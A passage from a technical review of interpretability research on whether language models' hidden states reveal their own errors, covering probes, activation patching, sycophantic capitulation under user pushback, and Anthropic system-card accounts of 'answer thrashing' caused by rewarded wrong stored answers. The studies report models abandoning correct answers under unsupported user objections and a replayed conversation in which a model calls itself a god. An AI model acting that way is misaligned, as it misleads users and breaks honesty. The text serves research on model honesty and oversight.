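| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65 | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53 | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33 | 0.98 | – |
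| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Yuan and colleagues cross-validated the probe by training it on four fifths of the 100 problems, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. The resulting scores are somewhat optimistic because they also used them to choose the layer. For four of the nine models, they did not test the probe on new problems.

The accuracies are also odd, because the 72-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than the 3-billion-parameter one. Yuan and colleagues limited the reasoning to 512 tokens, so the larger model may often have reached the limit before it gave an answer. If so, a probe could score well just by detecting unfinished solutions.

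### How much the text reveals

For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first step alone had an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 for full solutions in that test. Yuan and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier on the words of the first step, which reached only 0.59. They call the difference of 0.20 a "concealment gap". The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model's stated confidence was 4 or 5 while the probe put the probability of an error above 50%.

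The 0.79 comes from a sample of 89, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. The text classifier weighs words by how often they occur and can't check a calculation, so it can miss a mistake that any reader would notice, such as the 30 in the milk solution. The first step of that solution, 52 × 5 = 260, is correct, so a probe that predicted failure at that point would be forecasting an error instead of detecting one.

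The confidence ratings were also more informative than the two averages suggest. An AUROC of 0.67 means the model tended to rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones, although it rated nearly all of them highly. Part of the problem is where the threshold is set, as with the model that answered "YES" to every question.

Hidden-state probes outperform stronger text classifiers by a much smaller margin. Subhnil and colleagues gave a text classifier eleven features of the finished reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the answer appeared. The classifier's AUROC was 0.78 for their smaller Qwen3 model and 0.77 for the larger one, compared with 0.81 for a hidden-state probe on both models.

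*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each combination of two models and three sets of maths problems. Before a model wrote its first token, probes on its hidden states predicted whether it would solve the problem with 60–76% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the examples were successes. BERT, a small language model given only the text, reached 54–69%, and the probes' lead over it ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Hidden states seem to contain some information that these text classifiers miss, but much of the prediction is possible from the question alone.

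### Mistakes and difficult problems

As with the probes that Bulut examined, difficulty might explain much of this result. To control for this, Yuan and colleagues had models solve 50 problems five times each and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They report the difference between the average probe scores as Cohen's $d$, which measures it in standard deviations. If the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, $d$ converts to an AUROC:

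$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For Qwen2.5-3B, $d$ was 0.55, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. That is a real signal, but a long way from 0.95. The other values were 0.69 for Llama (an AUROC of 0.69), 0.63 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen (0.67) and 0.13 for the 14-billion one (0.54). For the model distilled from R1, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones. Each comparison rests on only 13 to 24 problems, because a model had to solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others for it to count.

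Bulut points out that Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty only in finished solutions, so difficulty may account for most of their first-step result. In a separate analysis of 22 maths problems, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training a probe, which removes most of the information about difficulty. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same problem was 0.49 after four tokens and 0.56 after 32. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones.

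The evidence is mixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predicting correctness across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but they did separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

Subhnil and colleagues studied errors in which a single step ruins a solution that could still have succeeded, the kind that best fits the idea of a model noticing its own mistake. A probe trained to predict whether final answers are right or wrong did badly on these errors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the ruined solutions at least 50% likely to be right, compared with 47% of wrong solutions that the model could have rescued at any point. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, rated the ruined solutions less likely to be right than the rescuable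 ones. The states therefore contain some information about the ruinous step, but whether a probe detects it depends on how the probe is trained.

### Four attempts to use the signal

If a model's hidden states signal its errors, researchers should be able to use that signal to make the model more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing so with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

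They began with steering. The probe's weights define an error direction $\hat w$, and at each step they subtracted the part of the hidden state that lay along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the error component, and larger values reverse it. The best setting raised accuracy by three percentage points in the smaller model and four in the larger. The strongest setting, $\alpha = 8$, lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points.

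Next, they sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The results for twelve solutions, in percent correct, were:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56 | 72 |
| Lowest error score | 62 | 70 |
| Most common answer | 75 | 75 |
| At least one of the twelve correct | 88 | 91 |

Correct solutions were nearly always available, but the probe was poor at picking them out. All twelve solutions were attempts at the same problem, so the probe could not use difficulty to choose among them. One would expect this failure if much of the 0.95 score came from telling problems apart.

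In the third test, the models revised their answers. Accuracy fell by three points when they revised every answer and rose by just one point when they revised only the answers known to be wrong. Even a perfect error detector would hardly have helped, because the models were limited by their ability to correct their work.

Yuan and colleagues patched hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the states cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and averaging the old and new states cut it to zero. In the larger model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, but Yuan and colleagues count this as a failure too. These last two percentages would fit a test of 15 problems, in which case the model gained two correct answers.

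Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because it predicts whether the reasoning has gone wrong, but changing the signal doesn't correct the reasoning.

The experiments support the practical part of this claim. They are weaker evidence that the signal has no causal role, because every test measured only accuracy. An error signal could affect whether a model checks its work or how confident it sounds, and these tests would not detect that. The patching result is also hard to interpret because hidden states from two different solutions may be incompatible, so blending them could produce nonsense regardless of what the error signal does.

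### Checking answers along the way

The signal does seem useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* studied reasoning models that often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try another approach. It split each response into sections with one intermediate answer each, and trained a probe to predict from a section's last hidden state whether its answer was right.

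For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe was also well calibrated, meaning that roughly 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be right were right. A probe trained on one set of maths problems worked nearly as well on another of similar difficulty, but probes trained on maths reached an AUROC of only 0.56–0.63 on logic.

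The researchers then stopped the model at the first answer that the probe considered at least 85% likely to be right. The model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 90%, it used 19% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. They conclude that the model contains information about its correctness that it doesn't use efficiently.

This success differs from the one Yuan and colleagues were looking for, because the probe accepted answers the model had already written and stopping early brought no real gain in accuracy. Boppana and colleagues also found no real gain when they stopped R1 early.

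The probe also had an easier task because it judged a particular answer just after the model had written it. One response could contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem, which the problem's difficulty alone can't distinguish. Bulut nevertheless predicts that the reported results would shrink substantially if the researchers compared only answers to the same problem.

### What another model's hidden states predict

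Saying that a model knows it is wrong suggests that it has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by comparing how well a model's own hidden states and those of a second model predict whether the first model's answers are right. To predict Llama's success, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and another on Gemma's, with both models reading the same questions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems.

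On the full sets, the other model's hidden states usually predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. That alone doesn't show that models lack private information, because the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe that picked up Gemma's private information about its own success would therefore also predict Llama's success fairly well.

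Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by testing the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage, which was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network. This pattern would fit a signal about whether the model is managing to retrieve a fact. On maths questions, a model's own hidden states had no advantage at any depth.

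Even for facts, the advantage was small. In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model, the advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the three factual sets, or 3–7% of the gap between the best other-model probe and a perfect score. These figures imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of at most about 0.6 on these questions, and often close to 0.5. Success on them is hard to predict because a question's overall difficulty helps little when only one of two similar models answered it correctly.

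The probes probably respond partly to a question's topic. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept 54–75% of their performance on factual questions and 76% on the MATH problems. A word like "eigenvalue" may be enough to suggest that a problem is hard. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, the probes did no better than chance under the same condition.

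If another model's hidden states predict a wrong answer equally well, the signal is better described as information about the problem than as awareness of a mistake. This weakens the claim that a model knows from the first step that its maths will fail. It challenges probes that read finished solutions less, because Ashuach and colleagues used only hidden states from the question, before any mistake existed. A matching test for those probes would run a second model over the first model's written solution. If the second model's states revealed the error just as well, any capable reader could find the information in the text.

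### Right sums behind wrong ones

In simple arithmetic, researchers have found the right answer itself in a model's hidden states, alongside the wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the late layers, the best probes of each kind were more than 90% accurate.

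The model got half of these sums wrong. Even if every error of a 90% accurate probe fell in that half, the probe would still have found the right digit for 80% of those sums.

The probe might have been adding the numbers itself. To check, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5 of 26, where other probes could recover the digits of the two numbers 88–100% of the time. Probes for the sum failed in the early layers even though the digits were available, so the later layers must contribute something. They think the probe is more likely refining partial, noisy information about the right answer than reading a clean copy of it from those layers.

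Here, a disagreement between the two probes indicates a mistake, so the error signal and the right answer come from the same evidence. Detectors built this way were over 90% accurate on plain sums, and over 80% accurate when Sun and colleagues applied them to the steps of worked solutions to word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and spoiled none of the right ones. That gain is modest for a detector this accurate, and it concerns single additions, where reaching the right answer takes one operation.

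### Moving failed reasoning into a new run

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) claims more broadly that failed reasoning about a whole problem often still contains what is needed to solve it. The paper uses activation patching to test Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

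1. The model reasons its way through a problem, and the researchers record the hidden states of every token it writes, at about half of the layers.
2. They give the model the same problem again, with an instruction to reply with only a number.
3. At one layer, they replace the hidden state of the last prompt token with the recorded state of a single token from the reasoning.
4. The model continues from there, and the researchers check the last number it writes.

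They repeated steps 2 to 4 for every recorded token and layer. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% when it had to answer directly. Qwen solved 89.2% with reasoning and 19.8% directly. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen.

Those percentages cover all the problems, including the large majority that the models had solved by reasoning. Llama's reasoning had failed on 211 problems, and at least one patch succeeded for 205 of these (97%).

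### One success in thousands of patches

Finding at least one success is weak evidence when so many patches are tried. If each patch had a 1% chance of producing the right answer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 patches would be $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. The experiment often involved more patches than that. A solution of 150 tokens, tested at 16 layers, gives 2,400, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance per patch would produce at least one success 91% of the time. Patches from neighbouring tokens and layers tend to have similar effects, so the number of independent tries is smaller. Still, finding at least one success in close to 100% of cases would not be surprising even if the hidden states contained very little information about the answer.

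The share of patches that succeed is more informative. For failed reasoning in Llama, the median share was 8.1% and the mean was 12.6%, so a typical failed solution had many successful patches. A randomly chosen successful solution had a higher share than a randomly chosen failed one 82% of the time.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance to the hidden state could produce the right answer. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the right answer, compared with 67% when the vectors pointed partly in the original direction (a cosine similarity of 0.5). The content of the hidden state therefore matters for most of the successes. But about a fifth of them needed nothing from the reasoning, and at a similar rate, random vectors would also succeed at least once on most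 problems.

### A stored solution or a fresh attempt

A successful patch could supply the solution, or it could make the model ignore the instruction to reply with only a number and start reasoning again. The problem is still in the prompt, so the model can try to solve it again.

In one example, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears, and the model must find how many fruits he has in total. Llama originally calculated 145% of 200 as 0.145 × 200, which gave 29 pears. The researchers then patched in the hidden state of the word "find" from that reasoning. The model wrote a new solution, in which it correctly calculated 45% of 200 as 90, added that to 200 to get 290 pears, and answered 490. Because the model worked out the answer again, the state of "find" need not have contained 490.

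The overall results for Llama suggest that much of the recovery comes from fresh reasoning. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when they led to a full written solution, but 10.8% of the time when they led to an immediate answer, hardly more than the 8.7% the model achieved without a patch.

States from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better (33.6%) than states from the last quarter (22.0%), and states from verbs worked better (41.8%) than states from the results of calculations (19.2%). If the states supplied a finished answer, we would expect the later states and the calculation results to work better. When the model had room to write, patching from the single best position and layer in the first quarter let it solve up to 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% it solved by reasoning normally.

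The lower success rate for failed reasoning has a similar explanation. Problems the model failed the first time are harder on average, so a fresh attempt at them would also fail more often, whatever the patched state contained.

Early hidden states may still carry something specific to the problem, such as a plan for solving it. Patching in a state from reasoning about a different problem would help test this. If that state worked just as well, the successes would show that the model can often solve the problem on a second attempt, and the failed reasoning might not have contained the solution.

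## Right reasoning followed by a wrong final answer

Sometimes a model's written reasoning reaches the right answer, but its reply gives a different one. The right answer is in the text, so no probe is needed to find it. This happened in the limes example, where a model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called that statement implausible, but researchers had caused it by steering the model. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports the same mismatch in unsteered models after a user kept challenging a right answer.

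### Eight objections and no new evidence

Each of their conversations had nine rounds. In the first, the model answered a question. In each of the other eight, the user objected and asked the question again. The objections included "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think and a claim to be an expert. Two of the eight objections named a specific wrong answer, and none offered any evidence. The order of the objections was random for each question, and the model could see all earlier rounds.

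Li and colleagues checked two things in every round: whether the final answer was right, and whether the reasoning concluded with the right answer. For the second, they had a language model, Qwen3-32B, read the reasoning and name the option it settled on, or reply "N" if it settled on none. This judge saw neither the question nor the correct answer, so it could not easily substitute its own solution. The two checks give four outcomes:

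| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning concludes the right answer | Both right | Unfaithful capitulation |
| Reasoning concludes a wrong answer | Right in spite of the reasoning | Both wrong |

They call the reasoning's conclusion "latent" knowledge, meaning text that anyone with access to the reasoning can read. Elsewhere in this field, "latent" usually refers to information in hidden states.

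One of their examples is a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The right answer was C, between two folds at the back of the mouth, and option D was "at all three sites". Qwen3-32B answered correctly, and the user asked "Are you sure?" In its reasoning, the model worked through the options again and wrote "The answer is C", but its reply gave D. It also wrote in its reasoning that "the user's initial answer was correct", although the user had not given one, so it seems to have attributed its own first answer to the user.

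### How often the reasoning was still right

The main measure covers questions that a model answered correctly at first and later got wrong. For each question, Li and colleagues took the first round with a wrong answer and checked whether the reasoning in that round still reached the right answer. They used 700 general-knowledge questions with four options (MT-Consistency) and 700 harder ones with up to ten (MMLU-Pro). The table shows how often the reasoning still reached the right answer, with the number of questions that went from right to wrong in brackets.

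| | MT-Consistency | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 50.7% (67) | 50.0% (40) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 12.8% (179) | 14.6% (82) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.7% (14) | 52.9% (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 19.0% (21) | 22.2% (9) |

The mismatch also occurs without lettered options. When the researchers removed the options from MT-Consistency and had Qwen3-32B answer in its own words, the mismatch rate was 55.1%. On GSM8K, the school maths problems, it was 32.0%. They attribute this to the answer being the last step of the calculation, which leaves little room for it to differ from the reasoning. But only 25 answers were lost on GSM8K, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 52%.

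Qwen3 models can run with separate reasoning on or off. Mismatches made up 13–15% of lost answers with reasoning off and 50% with it on, which Li and colleagues treat as evidence that reasoning causes the mismatch. The counts suggest a smaller effect, because much of the increase in share comes from a fall in other lost answers. Over the same 700 questions on MT-Consistency, turning reasoning on raised mismatches from 23 to 34 and cut other lost answers from 156 to 33. Even if mismatches had stayed at 23, their share would have risen from 13% to 41%. On MMLU-Pro, mismatches rose from 12 to 20 and other losses fell from 70 to 20. So reasoning mainly protected the model against being talked out of its answer altogether.

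The measurement may also be biased toward this result. With thinking off, there is no separate reasoning text, so the judge presumably read the reply, which contains the final answer. If so, the reasoning it judged could hardly disagree with that answer. The same applies to Gemma, which reasoned in its reply because the researchers had turned off its thinking mode and told it to finish with a line giving its final answer. They conclude that the mismatch depends on having a separate channel for reasoning. That may be right, but the Gemma figures rest on six mismatches in total, and Gemma differs from the other models in more than its format. Running Gemma with its thinking mode on would be a fairer test.

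A separate experiment tested five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning was still right in 51–82% of first losses with thinking on and 15–40% with it off, and the gap was smallest in the smallest model. For the 32-billion-parameter model with thinking on, the figure was 69%, compared with about 50% in the main experiment. The separate experiment presented the objections in a fixed order and used a different judge to read the reasoning, so the exact percentage evidently depends on such choices.

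### Checking the judge

To check whether the first judge was naming letters that the reasoning barely supported, Li and colleagues gave 260 of the same reasoning texts, with the same instructions, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On the 100 texts the first judge had classed as mismatches, GPT-4o named the same letter 86 times, found no clear conclusion 13 times and named a different letter once. When both the reasoning and the answer were right, it always found a conclusion. Reasoning that precedes a wrong answer therefore tends to be somewhat less decisive, and in a few of the mismatches the model may not have clearly favored one answer.

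The second judge could not catch every error the first one made, because both read texts cut to 6,000 characters (roughly a thousand words). Reasoning models often write more than that. If the cut removed the end, both judges would miss a late switch from the right answer to a wrong one.

Li and colleagues also report no comparable check on how they graded the final answers. If they marked a right answer as wrong, it would count as a mismatch whenever the reasoning was also right. The tonsil example shows that some of the mismatches are real, but we can't tell from one example how many are.

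### A likely letter that the model does not give

The researchers also applied forced answering after Qwen3-32B had finished reasoning. They added a short opening for the answer to the model's reasoning and measured the probability of each answer letter as the next token. In 83.8% of the mismatches, the right letter was the most likely one, even though the model had given a wrong one. The researchers infer that something "between the answer-slot distribution and the realized token" overrides the right answer.

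That can't be literally true if the probabilities come from the point where the model chose its letter. A model produces probabilities for the next token only after all its layers and attention heads have run, and the software then picks a token from those probabilities. No later step inside the model could favour the user's letter.

The results for the other outcomes help to show what the measurement captures. Li and colleagues describe it as covering 12,600 responses, but the detailed figures are for 477:

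| Reasoning | Final answer | Responses | Average probability of right letter | Right letter most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 0.96 | 98.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 0.82 | 83.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 197 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

In the last row, the model gave the right answer, but the measured probabilities almost always favoured a wrong one. So when the reasoning and the reply disagree, in either direction, the probabilities follow the reasoning and are a poor guide to the actual reply. They show which letter the model would give if it had to answer straight after reasoning, starting with words the researchers supplied.

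The most likely explanation is that the model loses the right answer partway through its actual reply, before it names an option. After its reasoning, Qwen3 may write several sentences to the user before giving a letter. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so an apology or a concession to the user could make a wrong letter more likely. The researchers tried four openings for the reply, including one that the model had generated naturally, and the right letter was still the most likely in 84–91% of the mismatches. But they do not specify whether the natural opening came from the same reply that ended in the wrong answer.

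Chance could also produce mismatches. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will occasionally pick an unlikely letter. With a 1% chance of this in each of eight rounds, 7.7% of questions would have at least one such slip, which is more than enough to account for the 34 mismatches on the 700 MT-Consistency questions. Mismatches also appeared from the first objection through the eighth, and no single round triggered them, as would be the case with random slips. Repeating each question eight times without any objection would show how many mismatches occur without pressure.

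Li and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the model's late attention to the wrong letter named by the user biases its reply. They report that the errors were concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong letter, which would be hard to attribute to chance. However, they give no figures for this and report no experiment on attention. Their explanation also can't account for the tonsil example, where the user had only asked "Are you sure?"

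A more direct test would replay the whole conversation, including the actual reply, and measure the probability of each answer letter at the token where the wrong one appears. If the wrong letter was the most probable, the researchers could work backwards through the reply to find where it became so. If the right letter was still much more probable, chance would be the better explanation.

### Making the answer match the reasoning

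Li and colleagues tried to fix wrong answers that followed right reasoning by having the model rewrite them. In every round, they compared the judge's letter with the model's final answer, and whenever the two differed, the model produced a new answer to match its reasoning. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to but harmed 56%, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and harmed 35%, and overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The model also changed its answers more often than before. On GSM8K, where mismatches were rare, accuracy hardly changed.

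They explain that reasoning under pressure mentions both the right option and the one the user has been pushing, so a rewritten answer may use either. A simpler problem is that the remedy applies whenever the reasoning and the answer differ, regardless of which is right. If "harmed" means that a right answer became wrong, then in at least 56% of the cases where the remedy was applied on MT-Consistency, the model had originally given the right answer despite reaching a wrong conclusion in its reasoning.

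The main measure can't show this possibility because it only includes cases where the model had lost the correct answer. In those cases, the reasoning was right about half the time. Across all cases where the reasoning and the final answer disagreed, the reasoning seems to have been right less often than the answer, at least on MT-Consistency. A disagreement is a good reason to recheck a response, but it isn't enough to determine which answer to keep.

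### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a stranger form of the same failure, which it calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers, with increasing signs of distress.

In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle, S. It reached the equation −S/2 = −12, which makes the area 24. The model first wrote 48. It then redid the multiplication, got 24, and announced a final answer of 48. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote, and tried again with the same result. It later blamed a demon and said its fingers were possessed. In its reply to the user, the model correctly multiplied both sides by −2 to get S = 24, then stated that the area is 48.

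Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly identified 48 as a mistake and 24 as the answer, and it judged its own output against 24, but it failed to give 24 as its final answer. Researchers seldom get such explicit evidence that a model has the right answer when it gives the wrong one. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, switched from C to D without comment.

Anthropic often found thrashing on problems where the training data contained a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its answer to a problem matches a stored one. The stored answer to the triangle problem was 48, which is wrong, so training had rewarded the model for giving it. Anthropic suggests that the model had memorised 48 and that this memory conflicted with its correct calculation.

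Two analyses of the model's internals support this. Both found the wrong answer, 48, in the model's processing before it began reasoning. In the first, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph traced "48" to a feature that promotes writing that number, and this feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. The second analysis used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. Given the hidden state of a token in the problem statement, the oracle generated a description of a classic geometry problem that included the words "the standard answer is 48".

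This is decent evidence for a memorised answer, but it comes from a single transcript. Anthropic does not report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then write 24, or how often wrong stored answers led to thrashing, how often the model simply learned them, and how often they had no effect. It also did not look for 24 in the hidden states, so the evidence that the model had the right answer comes entirely from what the model wrote.

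Each time the model wrote 48, it may have made the next 48 more likely, because it added another example of "the answer is 48" to its own input, and induction heads continue repeated patterns. Restarting the model after it had worked out 24, with the earlier mentions of 48 removed, would help separate this effect from that of the memorised answer.

### Features for panic and frustration

Anthropic also examined features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into simpler components. A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. A feature associated with apologetic admissions of errors, such as typos, was also active in many of the transcripts, and a feature for frustration was active in some.

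None of these features is specific to thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. The frustration feature also responded when the model kept arriving back at "I = I" while trying to solve an integral. These features therefore can't be used on their own to detect that a model is giving an answer it has recognised as wrong.

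When Anthropic interviewed the model about thrashing, one instance described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it" and considered it a plausible source of bad experience. The description fits the transcript well, but it is not independent evidence about the cause, because Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed.

### Thrashing in later models

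Thrashing recurred in Claude Mythos Preview. In that model's system card, Anthropic estimates that it occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Some cases didn't involve a wrong stored answer. For example, the model might try to write one variable name in code and keep producing another. Anthropic now attributes thrashing more broadly to memorised sequences, including wrong stored answers.

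In most cases, Mythos Preview recovered and gave the right output in its reply. Sometimes it gave up and returned an empty output, such as a list with no items. Anthropic averaged the model's representations of emotions over 40 examples and found that those for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong output. They stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered, while representations of calm and contentment did the reverse. This timing is more informative than the Opus 4.6 results because it ties the change to the start and end of the episode. But the model was also writing angry sentences then, and the representations may partly reflect those words.

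Later cards describe related behaviour without calling it thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a transcript in which the model repeatedly declares a decision about some code "FINAL" and then reverses it, swearing at one point. This looks more like indecision than an inability to write the intended answer, since the answer it intended kept changing. Swearing outbursts were rare, and both indecision and frustration were elevated in the earlier stages of training but declined by the end. In Claude Mythos 5, swearing and outbursts were more of a problem than indecision, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes their root cause as still uncertain.

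Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 counted training episodes in which the model committed to an answer and then changed it at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic estimates that only about 1% of the distress the model expressed in training came from broken or impossible tasks, and that the rest came from tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to check. Tasks with wrong stored answers would presumably count as broken, so they seem to explain little of the model's distress. They could still explain a larger share of true thrashing, which is much rarer and which the card does not count separately.

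### Pressure from a user and pull from training

In the pushback experiments, something in the conversation, or possibly chance, displaces the right answer, while in the triangle problem the wrong answer comes from the model's weights. If pressure caused the pushback errors, removing the user's objections should restore the right answer. The triangle problem has nothing equivalent to remove, but a memorised answer should be tied to a particular problem. If a researcher changed the triangle's measurements so that the area was 30, the pull towards 48 should weaken or disappear, while a user's objection should be about as effective as before.

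In the triangle problem, rewarding a wrong answer seems to have taught the model a single number and left its algebra intact. But one wrong answer to one problem is a mild test of whether such rewards could destroy a model's ability to find right answers. If thousands of training problems rewarded the same error, a model might learn a general method that produces it, and its reasoning would then lead to the wrong answer without any visible conflict.

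### What interpretability adds to the text

A program could find both the tonsil and triangle mismatches by comparing the end of the reasoning with the reply, without access to hidden states. Users often can't make this comparison because many products hide or summarise the reasoning, but the company running the model usually can.

Internal evidence is more useful for finding the cause. From the triangle transcript alone, 48 could be a slip that the model then kept repeating. The "say 48" feature shows that the model already favored 48 before the first calculation, which points to training as the cause and gives the developers a reason to check the stored answer. One attribution graph may be enough for this, because someone can then solve the problem and see that the stored answer is wrong.

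It could also help decide which answer to trust. The failed repair shows that a disagreement alone is not enough to decide this. If the model favoured an answer as soon as it read the problem, and that answer has no connection to its later calculation, the answer is suspect when the calculation disagrees. But early answers are often right, as Gemma 2 9B's were on the anachronism questions that Cox and colleagues used. An early "say 48" feature would look much the same if the area really were 48 and the model had then made an algebra mistake.

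## Conversations in which the internal representation of truth changes too

In the models trained to err for Bob, probes kept finding the right answer while the model gave a wrong one. The strongest evidence that hidden states do not always preserve the truth in this way comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They took a probe that separated true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B and found that after certain conversations it scored the false answers as true.

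### Fitting a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The correct answer was "Yes" for half of them. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state of the answer word. They then used logistic regression to find a direction that separates the hidden states of right answers from those of wrong ones. An answer's score along this direction is positive if its hidden state resembles those of right answers, and negative if it resembles those of wrong ones.

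They summarised the scores for a set of questions as a margin:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the score, $a_i^+$ the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the wrong one. Suppose one question asks whether chakras give off measurable energy (no) and another whether the idea of chakras comes from India (yes). Before a conversation, the right and wrong answers score +2 and −2 on the first question and +3 and −1 on the second, so the margin is 4 + 4 = 8. Afterwards they score −3 and +2 on the first and +2 and 0 on the second, so the margin is −5 + 2 = −3, even though the right answer to the second question still scores higher than the wrong one.

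### Opposite day

The first test was a short prompt in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of each real answer. Two questions with false answers followed, and in one the model said that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin on new factual questions shrank after the announcement and was negative by the end. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both results held in Qwen3 14B.

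Gemma's internal representation of the facts may not have changed, because the direction may have tracked the answer the prompt called for, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted the direction again, adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set and labelling them by the real facts. A direction that tracked the prompted answer would misclassify those examples, so the new one had to work in both settings.

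They then replayed two conversations to Gemma and tested the new direction along the way. One was a published conversation in which another model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, written by Google's Gemini, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On questions about the topic of each conversation, the margin became negative again. The percentages of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly show a similar change:

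| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because people disagree about what a model should say about its own consciousness. The reversal also appeared in nearly all the layers where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model. When Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J false examples, its middle layers were more accurate than its output. Gemma's later layers had no similar stage where the right answers still scored higher than the wrong ones.

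### Where the reversal stops

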